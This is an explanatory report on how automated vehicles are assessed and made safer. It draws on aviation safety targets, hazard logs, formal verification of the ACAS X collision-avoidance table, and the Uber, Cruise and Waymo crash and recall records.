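ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) lists the main areas of safe driving covered by the government's draft Statement of Safety Principles, which include obeying traffic rules, responding to hazards, protecting vulnerable road users and behaving predictably. ITS UK, an association of transport technology organisations, supports the draft but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. This request is notable because industry groups often ask for fewer rules. If the shuttle brakes hard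 for a plastic bag once a week, one assessor may call that unpredictable and another may call it cautious. With a limit on unnecessary hard braking per thousand trips, the manufacturer would know before applying whether the shuttle's braking was acceptable.

### Aviation starts with a failure target

Aircraft makers have to meet numerical targets, which they set before the design is finished. ARP4761A, a guideline SAE published in 2023, describes a sequence of safety assessments that runs alongside the design of an airliner.

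Engineers start with a functional hazard assessment. They take each function, such as slowing the aircraft after landing, and work out how severe its loss would be at each stage of a flight. That severity sets how rare the loss has to be:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |
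| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people on board | 1 in 10 million |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Minor | Slightly smaller margins or more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |

Engineers next carry out preliminary assessments, using fault trees and similar methods to check whether the planned design could meet the targets. If one hydraulic supply is not reliable enough for the brakes, the designers add a second while this still only requires changing a drawing. In the final assessments, engineers check the finished design against the same targets, using test results and failure data. Throughout, they also look for shared causes of failure, such as a burst tyre that cuts both hydraulic lines. The rules also require that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophic effect.

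Regulators set the target of one in a billion by dividing up a total allowable risk. At the time, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, so they allowed each a hundredth of that rate, or one per billion hours. This deals with the problem of combined risk that Koopman and Widen see in cars.

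No manufacturer can confirm a failure rate as low as one per billion flight hours by flying, since the rule of three would require three billion hours without a failure. The figure comes from analysis instead and can be badly wrong, as it was for the airliner batteries that failed twice in two weeks.

The targets also do not work for software, which does not wear out. Regulators instead require more rigorous development where a software error would do more harm. For the most critical software, engineers must trace every requirement to code and test every condition that affects a decision. A neural network can pass these checks without anyone learning much about it, because its behaviour depends on its weights.

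European and American aviation regulators are therefore working on additional rules for machine learning. In a 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency set out what it calls learning assurance, which requires developers to justify their data, training and tests, much as AMLAS does. The paper covers systems that assist people or work with them, and leaves more independent systems for later. The agency opened a consultation on its first proposed rules in November 2025.

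The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap distinguishes between models that engineers freeze before use and models that keep learning in service. A frozen model at least stays the same as the one the assessor tested. The roadmap also recommends starting with uses where an error does little harm. Carmakers have done nearly the opposite. Pedestrian detection, one of the most safety-critical tasks in a driverless car, was among the first they gave to neural networks.

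European drone rules differ from both because, for medium-risk flights, the authority approves an operation rather than a type of machine. The operator assesses how many people are below the route and how likely the drone is to meet other aircraft. If the risk is higher, the operator must meet more safety requirements and provide stronger proof. At the lowest level the operator can declare that it meets a requirement, while at the highest an independent body has to check. An operator may therefore need little evidence to inspect a field with a drone, but a great deal to deliver parcels over a town with the same one. A similar rule for the shuttle would require its operator to consider the hospital patients on its route, which a general approval of the vehicle might not.

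### Does approval move the experiment onto the road?

None of the road rules requires a developer to prove in advance that its vehicle crashes less than a human driver. In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) argues that European approval never resolves the uncertainty about how these vehicles will behave. He identifies three changes in Regulation 2022/1426: operational design domains limit where the vehicles drive, scenario tests judge the behaviour of the whole system instead of the workings of its parts, and road testing and surveillance after sale remove the boundary between testing a vehicle and using it. He concludes that the public therefore become subjects in an experiment that keeps being extended.

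He is right that uncertainty remains, since regulators can't demand 272 million miles without a death from a company that has not launched. Supporters of the UN rules partly agree. In its statement *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the international motoring federation FIA calls the rules a beginning and not the definitive validation of the technology.

But authorities can accept Eriksson's argument and still grant approval. A stricter test before launch would also leave some uncertainty, and if the vehicles are safer than human drivers, every year of delay means more injuries. The more important question is how many people the experiment puts at risk before somebody notices that it is going badly.

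Suppose a new robotaxi fleet injures people at twice the human rate. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers cause about ten reported injuries in 13 million miles. An authority could decide to suspend the fleet if it reaches 16 injuries over that distance. A fleet that matched human drivers would reach that threshold by chance about 5% of the time, while the robotaxi fleet would reach it 84% of the time. On average, the robotaxi fleet would injure 20 people over the full distance, ten more than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would cover the distance in seven months.

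Ten extra injuries are a real harm, and the people hurt did not agree to take part. The harm is limited if the company starts with a small fleet, reports every injury and knows in advance when it has to stop. A launch with 10,000 cars would cover the same distance in about two days, before anyone had time to analyse the reports. Caps on fleet size and a stopping rule therefore protect the public more than a few extra weeks on a test track.

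This kind of monitoring does not work for a single shuttle. At the shuttle's limit of 0.3 serious injuries per million trips, it would take about 900 years for ten serious injuries to occur. The authority can only investigate every near miss and look for warning signs, such as more unfamiliar encounters than predicted in the safety case. Eriksson's criticism is strongest for small services like this, because the experiment would run for the vehicle's whole life without producing a result.

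### What outsiders can check: the Tesla approval

Public monitoring also depends on what the authority discloses. In April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved a Tesla system then called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which Tesla now sells in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving. Despite the system's former name, a driver must watch the road, be able to take the wheel at once and remain responsible throughout, so the approval does not fall under the rules for driverless vehicles.

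The approval rests partly on Article 39 of the EU's general law on vehicle approval, which allows exemptions for new technology that existing rules do not permit. An applicant must describe the safety implications and present test results proving that the technology is at least as safe as those rules require. RDW reports that it examined the system for more than a year and a half on its test track and public roads. It argues that the system improves road safety when used correctly, and that strict driver monitoring makes it safer than other driver assistance.

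The public cannot check that conclusion. Kirkham and Mannes (2026) report in *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret* that RDW will not explain how it evaluated the system or why it judged it safe. RDW says disclosure would violate Tesla's commercial secrets. Tesla agrees, and emails that Reuters obtained show Tesla had pressed RDW since late 2024 to keep the documents confidential. Experts in European vehicle-safety law told Reuters that RDW was withholding far too much.

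Auto Express' *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech finally approved* quotes Tesla's claim that collisions are up to seven times less likely per kilometre with the system on. RDW told Reuters that it did not rely on Tesla's statistics, which a Reuters investigation had found highly exaggerated. Even accurate figures would not show how often the system makes mistakes, because they would describe the system together with a driver who corrects them.

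Tesla also reported more than a million kilometres of internal testing on EU roads in 17 countries, according to Heise's *Tesla FSD in the EU*. The testing covered a broad range of roads but a short distance. Even if nobody was injured, it would show only that the injury rate, again with a supervising driver in the car, is less than about six times that of US human drivers.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group in Brussels, argues that no public evidence supports RDW's claim of a positive contribution. It points to two US federal investigations, one of which concerns Teslas running red lights. RDW replies that the software in European cars is different and not comparable. That is a fair objection to treating the American incidents as proof of a fault in Europe, but it applies equally to American crash statistics that favour Tesla. The main evidence is therefore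 the European tests, which are unpublished.

Without revealing how Tesla's software works, RDW could publish the situations it tested, the pass mark for each, and the number of times the driver had to intervene. Outside engineers could then judge whether the tests were demanding. For instance, they could see whether RDW tested the system on icy roads, which regulators in Nordic countries had doubts about, according to EVMagz. Drivers also need to know the system's weaknesses because they have to intervene, even if Tesla objects that competitors could learn them from the results.

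The approval could also have effects well beyond the Netherlands. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* explains that if the EU's member states authorise the system, the Commission must then move to change the general rules for driver assistance. ETSC objects that a committee would be making a major policy decision behind closed doors. Other countries would also depend on RDW after approval. ETSC reports that a Swiss representative asked in July whether RDW would analyse in-service reports for countries that adopt the approval, and RDW answered that it would contact a country's authorities if a situation arose there.

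The committee has discussed the system at two meetings without voting, according to The News International's *EU delays key talks to approving Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). It may vote at its next meeting on 15 December 2026, which follows a postponement that The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reported in November. France has announced that it will vote in favour (Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026)). RDW approved the system eight months ago, but member states are still finding things to correct. Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* (2026) reports that the Commission has confirmed that Tesla must make safety-related changes before the system can get EU-wide approval.

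## How does an assessment change a design?

An approval authority can refuse a system until its maker improves it, but the designers have to work out what to change. Most findings reach them much earlier, from their own company's analysts. Engineers track these findings in a *hazard log*, which lists every known hazard, its causes, the person responsible for it, and what that person has done about it.

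One of the loss scenarios from the shuttle's STPA involves a man who bends down to tie his shoe in front of the stopped shuttle. His entry in the log might start like this, with invented numbers as before:

| Field | Entry 27 |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The shuttle moves towards a person |
| Cause | The detectors lose a person who bends down, and the software takes "no report" to mean "path clear" |
| Estimated risk | 0.1 serious injuries per million trips |
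| Requirement | To be written |
| Measure | To be chosen |
| Evidence | None yet |
| Responsible | Head of driving software |
| Status | Open |

The estimate assumes that the shuttle stops for a pedestrian 200,000 times per million trips and that the detectors lose the person in one of every 10,000 stops, or 20 times. The shuttle hits the person in one in ten of these cases, and only one in 20 of those collisions causes a serious injury, because the shuttle has just begun to move. This gives 0.1 serious injuries per million trips. The safety case allows 0.1 for all listed situations together, and the others already account for 0.09, so the designers must cut this risk by at least nine tenths.

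### From a finding to a requirement

Nouri (2024), in *Accelerating the Design Phase*, a thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, describes how carmakers turn a hazardous event into instructions for engineers. They write requirements at several levels of detail and link each one to the level above. For entry 27, the result might be:

- Safety goal: The shuttle must not move off towards a person.
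- Functional requirement: After stopping for a person, the shuttle must stay stopped until it has positive evidence that the path is clear.
- Technical requirement: A sensor must cover the ground from the front bumper to 2 metres ahead and detect a crouching adult or a small child.
- Software requirement: Sensor data more than 0.2 seconds old do not count as evidence.

Ideally, the functional requirement does not mention any technology, so the designers can write it before they decide how to meet it. The technical and software requirements depend on the measure they choose.

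### The order of preference

Engineers prefer measures that depend as little as possible on a person or a machine acting correctly at the critical moment. They first try to remove the hazard. If that is impractical, they add a safeguard, then consider restricting the operational design domain, and rely on warnings only as a last resort. Standards for factory machinery have long used a similar order, with safe design first, guards second and warnings last.

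| Type of measure | Example for entry 27 | Cost | Serious injuries left per million trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | A fenced lane for the shuttle | €4 million and two years of building | Almost none |
| Add a safeguard | A laser scanner at bumper height | €3,000 per shuttle and a month of testing | 0.005 |
| Restrict the domain | No service to the busy station forecourt | A third of the passengers | 0.04 |
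| Warn people | A chime before the shuttle moves off | €100 per shuttle | 0.07 |

The fence would work even if all the shuttle's software failed, but the scanner has to work properly, and its assumed miss rate in the table is one crouching person in 20. A cheaper safeguard would be software that remembers the man for a few seconds after losing sight of him. But he may spend longer than that on his shoe, and a much longer memory would keep the shuttle waiting for people who have left.

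Restricting the domain needs no new parts, but the town ordered a shuttle that connects the station with the hospital. The chime is the cheapest measure but achieves the least, because the man has to hear it, realise that it is meant for him and get up in time. Some hospital patients can't do all of that.

Only the fence and the scanner reduce the risk below 0.01. The town can't afford the fence, so the designers choose the scanner.

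### A fix with a hazard of its own

Before the company orders any scanners, the analysts examine the new design. The shuttle now waits until the scanner shows empty ground, so a plastic bag against the bumper can keep it from leaving. Suppose this happens at one of every 100 stops, or about once a day at 100 trips a day. Each time, the shuttle may block the ambulance entrance until the remote operator looks at the video and releases it.

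The operator soon gets used to releasing the shuttle for bags and leaves. The video is also two seconds old, so somebody may have stepped back in front of the shuttle. If a person is in the way in one of every 200 releases, that is 10 cases per million trips. With the same chances of a collision and a serious injury as before, these cases add 0.05 serious injuries per million trips, which cancels half of the improvement.

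The designers respond with a second safeguard. After a remote release, the shuttle moves forward at 2 km/h, and a soft bumper stops it as soon as it touches anything. This reduces the share of collisions that cause a serious injury from 1 in 20 to 1 in 500.

| Design | Injuries after automatic restarts | Injuries after remote releases | Total per million trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.100 | None | 0.100 |
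| With the low scanner | 0.005 | 0.050 | 0.055 |
| With the low scanner and soft bumper | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.007 |

The engineers then test the assumptions behind the new total. If the scanner detects a crouching dummy in all of 60 runs, the rule of three supports its assumed miss rate of 1 in 20. The operator's assumed error rate of 1 in 200 needs 600 releases without a mistake, which are easier to arrange with recorded video at a desk than on the street. The engineers also repeat the earlier braking tests, in case the new parts have changed something else.

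A reviewer independent of the measure's designer checks the evidence before closing the entry. The reviewer records the tested software version, the remaining risk of 0.007 and the changes that would reopen the entry, such as a slower video link or a bumper at a different height. The entry stays in the log because a later change may undo the fix.

### ACAS X: checking a table nobody wrote by hand

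Verifiers from outside the design team published findings over several years on ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for airliners. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began formal research on it in 2009 as a successor to an older system called TCAS. If two aircraft are about to come too close, ACAS X advises the pilot to climb, descend or limit the aircraft's vertical speed. The system is not fully autonomous, because the pilot still flies the aircraft, but people did not write its rules one by one.

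The designers of ACAS X gave a computer a model of how aircraft move and a scoring system, with a large penalty for a near collision and a small one for each alert. The computer scored every possible advisory in billions of situations and stored the results in a table. In flight, ACAS X looks up the current situation and normally issues the advisory with the best score. As with a neural network, an assessor can't find the reason for a decision by reading the numbers in the table.

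*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) got around this by comparing the table with a separate calculation of what is safe. For each advisory, the researchers worked out the positions and speeds from which a pilot who obeys it is certain to avoid a near collision, defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet (about 150 metres) horizontally and 100 feet (30 metres) vertically. For example, if a pilot is told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, the lowest permitted path is a short curve followed by a steady climb. Another aircraft that stays far enough below this path is safe, because a pilot who obeys the advisory will be on or above it.

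The researchers call these sets of positions and speeds *safe regions*. They proved the regions correct with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. A computer then looked up the table's advisory at each of its 648,591,384,375 points and checked whether the point was in the safe region for that advisory. The researchers counted a point as a counterexample if it was outside that region but another advisory would have been safe.

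In one counterexample, an aircraft with ACAS X is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. A second aircraft, 4,000 feet away and 1,200 feet higher, is descending at the same rate. If both continue, they will pass about 1,000 feet apart vertically. But the table's advisory is "do not climb". The pilot levels off, and 22 seconds later the aircraft are 67 feet apart vertically, with almost no horizontal distance between them.

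### What the counterexamples mean

The proof assumes that the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed, that the pilot's own aircraft does not turn, and that ACAS X has the exact positions of both aircraft. In the comparison, the pilot reacts either at once or after three seconds. It covers only the points in the table, not the situations between them, and leaves out corrections that ACAS X makes in flight, for example near the ground. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) later dropped the assumption about the other aircraft. Their proofs cover cases where its pilot manoeuvres, even unhelpfully, as long as the aircraft with ACAS X can manoeuvre well enough to compensate.

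Jeannin and colleagues found about 15 billion counterexamples with a three-second delay, or 2.3% of all points. The count weights rare and common situations equally, so 2.3% is not the share of encounters in which ACAS X gives bad advice. The other 97.7% of points are not all safe, because they include situations in which no advisory can guarantee safety.

The percentage may also be too low. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) reports almost the same number of counterexamples, but from a check of only the roughly 196 billion points where no earlier advisory was in force. If the first comparison had the same limit, the share is closer to 8%.

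Many of the 15 billion counterexamples were false alarms, because the researchers had assumed that the pilot would follow the first advisory forever, whereas ACAS X can strengthen or reverse its advice. When they allowed for one follow-up advisory, the number fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed reaction times and accelerations.

A lower count of counterexamples does not always mean a safer system. Under one set of assumptions, there are 266 million counterexamples for a pilot who reacts immediately and only 32 million for one who takes five seconds. The count falls because a point is a counterexample only if a better advisory exists, and a slow reaction leaves fewer situations in which any advisory can still guarantee safety.

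Designers can't examine even 32 million points one by one. To make the results easier to use, Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues (2017), in *Formally Verified Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Aircraft Dynamics*, sampled 589,560 points with ACAS X on both aircraft and found 29,295 counterexamples. In a simulation of the full system, 3,301 of these ended in a near collision.

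In all 3,301 cases, the aircraft were approaching each other slowly, at 10 to 200 feet per second horizontally. At 100 feet per second, two aircraft can take up to 10 seconds to get clear of each other, and the system's assumptions about how long this could take were wrong. The designers therefore had one assumption to correct instead of thousands of separate situations.

### What the developers did with them

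The verifiers' papers report several responses by the developers but leave out much of the detail:

| Finding | Reported response | What the papers leave out |
|---|---|---|
| "Do not climb" advice that leads to a near collision | The developers worked on the system's timing estimates | Whether this removed all such cases |
| Billions of counterexamples | Many became stress tests for the full system | How many led to a design change |
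| Unstable estimates of the distance between aircraft | The developers improved the tracking in later versions | How many near collisions this prevented |
| Near collisions during slow approaches | The developers were "actively" addressing the problem | What they changed and whether it worked |

These accounts come from the verifiers themselves, who may overstate their influence. Kouskoulas and colleagues write that their group's analysis found hundreds of millions of unsafe conditions that standard simulations and tests had not identified. But Jeannin and colleagues acknowledge that the developers' simulations had independently revealed the problem with "do not climb". Both can be true, because a simulation can reveal a type of fault without showing how many situations the fault affects.

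The developers also deliberately left some counterexamples unfixed. ACAS X is designed to avoid disturbing pilots unnecessarily, so it sometimes waits before giving stronger advice. According to Kouskoulas and colleagues, the system had no precise requirements, only the informal goal of improving on TCAS in both safety and alerts. Without a limit like the shuttle's 0.01, it is hard to decide whether a counterexample needs a fix.

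The verifiers also proposed fixes. Jeannin and colleagues discussed three with the developers:

- *Recompute the table* with a heavy penalty for advisories outside their safe regions. This changes the design at its source, but somebody has to choose the penalty.
- *Replace unsafe advisories* with a separate component. This gives a strong guarantee as long as the proof's assumptions hold, but adds a part that engineers have to build and check.
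- *Adjust the scores in flight* so that unsafe advisories become less attractive. This is the easiest to fit in, because ACAS X already adjusts scores for other reasons.

In *Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks*, Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues describe an add-on they built to adjust the scores. They tested it in simulation on 12,109 encounters chosen because ACAS X handled them badly. ACAS X alone had a near collision in about 90% of them, and the add-on reduced this to about 45%. When the simulated sensors were as accurate as the proofs assumed, the add-on prevented every near collision. The remaining failures came from sensor noise, which in one encounter made the estimated distance jump between 50 and 800 feet.

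The researchers also checked whether the add-on created new problems. A safer advisory often means a reversal, in which a pilot who has started to climb has to descend instead. In the difficult encounters, the add-on did not make reversals a bigger problem. In 500,000 encounters typical of US airspace, the risk of a near collision was 1.63 in 10,000 with the add-on and 1.69 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. So the add-on helped in rare, dangerous situations without noticeably raising the risk in ordinary ones. The researchers call for more development and evaluation before anyone uses it, and do not report whether the FAA adopted it.

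### Early and late findings

Engineers commonly hold that early findings can change the basic design, while late ones mostly add warnings and paperwork. The shuttle shows why this is plausible. Before the maker orders the bodywork, it can make room for the low scanner by changing a drawing. Once 200 shuttles are in service, it has to rebuild every front end and ask the authority to approve the change. The maker may then prefer to add a chime and a page in the operator's manual, even though the chime leaves 14 times as much risk as the low scanner was supposed to.

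Evidence for the general claim is harder to find than arguments for it. In *Towards Computational Functional Hazard Assessment (CFHA)*, NASA researchers Mbaye, Hulse and colleagues warn that a poor early hazard assessment can produce the wrong requirements, leaving the system unsafe even after rigorous testing. The child behind the parked van is an example, but the researchers do not measure how often this happens.

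ACAS X provides some evidence for checking a system early. Jeannin and colleagues present the work on its timing estimates as a benefit of early verification. The system was about five years from its planned introduction, so the developers could still change how it worked instead of warning pilots about its advice. But the developers' own simulations had also found the fault, so the case supports early checking in general more than early proof. It also lacks a comparison with a similar fault found late.

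The older TCAS suggests that a system's structure, as well as the timing of a finding, affects how easily the design can be changed. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, its logic has so many interdependent parts that only a small group of people understand it well enough to improve it. Experts eventually agreed to move to a more flexible structure. With ACAS X, designers can change a penalty and have a computer produce a new table. The verifiers can reuse their proofs because the safe regions do not depend on the table. They only have to repeat the comparison, which took about eight days on a cluster of 480 processor cores.

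A company could test the claim about timing on its own hazard log by dating each entry and checking which measure the designers chose. If late entries end in warnings more often than early entries with similar risks, the claim is true for that company. The risks have to be similar because late findings may be less serious.

### Keeping up with new software

Suppose the shuttle gets new software every six weeks and its hazard log has 200 entries. If rechecking each entry takes an hour, one engineer needs five weeks to recheck them all, which leaves only a week before the next version arrives.

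ISO 26262 requires a *change impact analysis* before a modification. As Nouri explains, engineers identify which documents and parts the change affects, and how. They can do this by following the links between requirements at different levels. If the analysis narrows the 200 entries to 30, the engineer needs less than a week. However, a missing link can hide an entry that the change affects.

Vöst and Wagner (2016), in *Keeping Continuous Deliveries Safe*, argue that running the old safety tests on a new version is not enough, because the tests come from a safety analysis that may itself be out of date. For example, a new version of the shuttle's software might ignore anything the scanner detects for less than 0.3 seconds, so that the shuttle no longer waits for blowing leaves. It passes all 60 runs with crouching dummies because the dummies keep still, but the scanner may detect a fidgeting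 child only in short flashes. An engineer who goes back to entry 27 can notice this and add a moving dummy to the tests. Vöst and Wagner propose that the team treat the safety analysis like source code, updating and delivering it with every change.

Keeping a safety analysis up to date as the software changes is difficult when people do the analysis by hand. *Towards Continuous Safety Assessment in Context of DevOps* (2021) reports that experts still work through fault trees and FMEA manually, and calls for tools that carry software changes into the analysis automatically. Nouri and colleagues screened 181 papers on rapid, safe development of autonomous driving and selected 19. These proposed 20 solutions, but only one was for updating the safety analysis in each cycle, and it came from a single source.

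They found no published solution for tracing how a change in safety affects cybersecurity, or the reverse, and different teams often handle the two. On the shuttle, a security team might encrypt the video link to the remote operator and add a second of delay. The operator would then release the shuttle using a picture that is three seconds old instead of two. The safety team will not reopen entry 27 unless somebody tells them about the added delay.

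Nouri has tried to speed up the analysis in two ways. One is a version of STPA that suppliers can apply to their own parts while treating the rest of the vehicle as a black box, so that several teams can work at once without revealing trade secrets. The other uses language models to draft the hazard analysis and safety requirements. Nine experts from three companies reviewed the drafts, and a carmaker's team later tried an improved version. They found the tool useful, but its output included irrelevant and badly worded requirements. They insisted that people supervise the tool and review its output, which takes up some of the time saved in drafting.

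Frequent retraining causes a further problem because engineers can't trace a retrained network's changes to particular requirements. They have to assume that anything depending on the network may have changed. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) includes change impact analysis for software updates and applies its framework to a driving system from Wayve, in which AI handles the whole driving task. Separate safeguards make the problem more manageable. If the shuttle's low scanner runs its own small program, a new pedestrian detector does not invalidate the 60 runs with crouching dummies.

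Mbaye and colleagues propose keeping an aircraft's hazard assessment up to date with data from operation. Software would search accident and incident reports for possible hazards, and an analyst would decide which are relevant. The team would describe the aircraft's functions in a model and simulate what happens when they fail or conditions change. When new data arrive or the design changes, the team would update the model and rerun the simulations. A shuttle operator could similarly update its assessment with records of how often bags block a restart.

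The proposal is still a concept, and the paper lists several weaknesses. Some reporting schemes are voluntary, so their data are incomplete. Simulations take considerable effort to build and validate, and they still reflect the analyst's assumptions. If nobody in the simulation bends down in front of the shuttle, rerunning the simulation after every update will not reveal the hazard in entry 27.

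## What do designers learn from accidents and from service?

Vehicles in service meet situations that their simulations did not include. Detailed public records show how three American developers responded. Uber rebuilt its software and its safety organisation after a death. Cruise corrected its software within weeks of a crash but lost its permit, partly because of what it had failed to tell regulators. Waymo usually finds and corrects faults quickly, but some dangerous behaviour has come back after a fix.

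### Uber: a pedestrian the software kept relabelling

The test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in March 2018 belonged to Uber. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own data. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software classified her as follows:

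| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating | Stationary, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, and each time the software relabelled her, it erased the record of her movement, as Molloy and McDermid noted. The software never identified her as a pedestrian, although they mistakenly say it did so 1.2 seconds before impact. Even with the right label, it might not have predicted her path, because it did not treat crossing away from a crosswalk as something a pedestrian might intend. It could predict such a crossing only from an unbroken record of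 the person's movement.

By 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding her would have taken harder braking than the design allowed. The software then suppressed braking for one second, a delay the designers had added because they feared false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator in the driver's seat got no warning during that second. Afterwards the software sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because the designers had ruled out hard braking merely to soften a collision. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

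Removing the delay alone would have changed little. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, but it took 1.4 seconds to reach that level because braking could increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that a car braking within these limits from 1.2 seconds before the actual impact would have hit the pedestrian at about 35 mph. With the faster build-up that Uber later allowed, it would have hit her at about 23 mph.

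The design therefore depended on the operator, who had already completed this route 73 times. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time. It names her distraction as the probable cause, but it also says that people are very poor at monitoring automation and get worse as the automation gets more reliable.

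Uber had removed two other safeguards. The converted Volvo's factory automatic emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's path. The factory system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other 3, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors. Uber had also gone from two operators per car to one in autumn 2017, which let it put more cars on the road.

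### What Uber already knew

Uber knew that people crossed outside crosswalks. Its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators said they routinely met such pedestrians, and their training included motorised dummies that stepped into the road. The people who trained operators had therefore prepared for a hazard that the developers of the prediction software had left to the operator.

Uber also had evidence that operators were not watching the road. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 of them breaking its ban on phones, even though supervisors seldom checked the in-car video, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. The company retrained nine and dismissed nine. A safety manager might have read the 18 cases as a sign that the main safeguard was failing across the fleet. Uber's self-driving division had over 1,000 employees but no dedicated safety manager,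 safety department or formal safety plan. The head of operations managed safety on top of other duties and had no experience in safety management.

When Uber resumed road tests in December 2018, it had changed all of this:

| Before the crash | After the crash |
|---|---|
| One-second delay before hard braking | No delay |
| No hard braking just to soften a collision | Hard braking even if a collision is unavoidable |
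| Braking builds up by 5 metres per second squared each second | Limit raised to 20 |
| A new label erases earlier positions | The software keeps them |
| Pedestrians cross only at crosswalks | Crossing elsewhere is a possible goal |
| Volvo's emergency braking off | On, after Uber moved its own radars to another frequency |
| One operator, with rare checks of the video | Two operators, and a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away |
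| No safety department | A separate department under experienced safety managers |

Uber also let any employee ask for a halt to testing, and cut its top test speed from 45 to 25 mph. It simulated the crash with the new software, which started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the pedestrian. This result was to be expected, since the designers knew which crash the software had to avoid. The NTSB thought the changes to the organisation might bring the most benefit in the long run. Uber expected to finish introducing its safety management system by 2024, but in December 2020 it agreed to sell its self-driving division.

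### Cruise: a safe stop that was not safe

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. According to Fortune (2024), the robotaxi ran over her and stopped, but its software misclassified the crash as a side impact. It then started to pull over with the woman pinned underneath and dragged her 20 feet (6 metres), severely injuring her.

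Pulling over after a minor scrape is sensible, and stopped robotaxis had been a nuisance in the same city. Thieme and colleagues describe how more than half a dozen of them blocked a street for a couple of hours in June 2022, and suggest that finding a parking space before stopping might have been less disruptive. But any rule for pulling over has to exclude cases like the Cruise crash. The shuttle's designers had already required it to stay stopped until it has positive evidence of a clear path. After a collision, that evidence has to cover the space under the vehicle as well.

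In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that they would stay put after a crash of this kind. It told NHTSA that, without the update, a similar crash with a serious injury might happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a developer would have to drive 30 million to 300 million miles without one to show that such crashes are rarer than that. Test driving was therefore unlikely to reveal the fault before launch. Analysts could have found it by asking when the command "pull over" would be unsafe.

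### What Cruise told the regulators

Fortune reports that in its early communications with some regulators, Cruise said only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise's statement, one reason was that at a meeting on the morning after the crash, the company had not disclosed that the car had dragged her.

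The company then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise said it had tried to send regulators the full 45-second video, but only part of it got through because of "internet connectivity issues" (Electrek, 2024). A bad connection doesn't explain why nobody at the meeting mentioned the dragging. In its review, the law firm blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators (quoted in Fortune, 2024).

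Luu, who published a condensed version of the review, argues that the conduct it condemns is normal in the technology industry and probably more open than that of most large companies. If so, other software companies could make the same mistake when they start running vehicles.

Cruise corrected the fault with one software update, but its handling of the fault had far greater consequences. Its chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

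### Waymo's recalls

A recall of a robotaxi rarely involves a garage. The company owns the fleet and usually sends out new software, often before it files the recall. The report to NHTSA is still useful, because it puts the fault and the fix on public record. Waymo has filed these:

| Filed | Fault | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Mispredicted the path of a towed pickup truck | 444 | Software |
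| June 2024 | Hit a utility pole in an alley | 672 | Software and maps |
| May 2025 | Hit gates, chains and similar barriers | 1,212 | Software |
| December 2025 | Drove on past stopped school buses | 3,067 | Software |
| May 2026 | Slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes | 3,791 | Interim limits on bad-weather driving, new maps |
| June 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Software and operational changes |
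| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Interim: no freeway driving |
| November 2026 | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 | Software |

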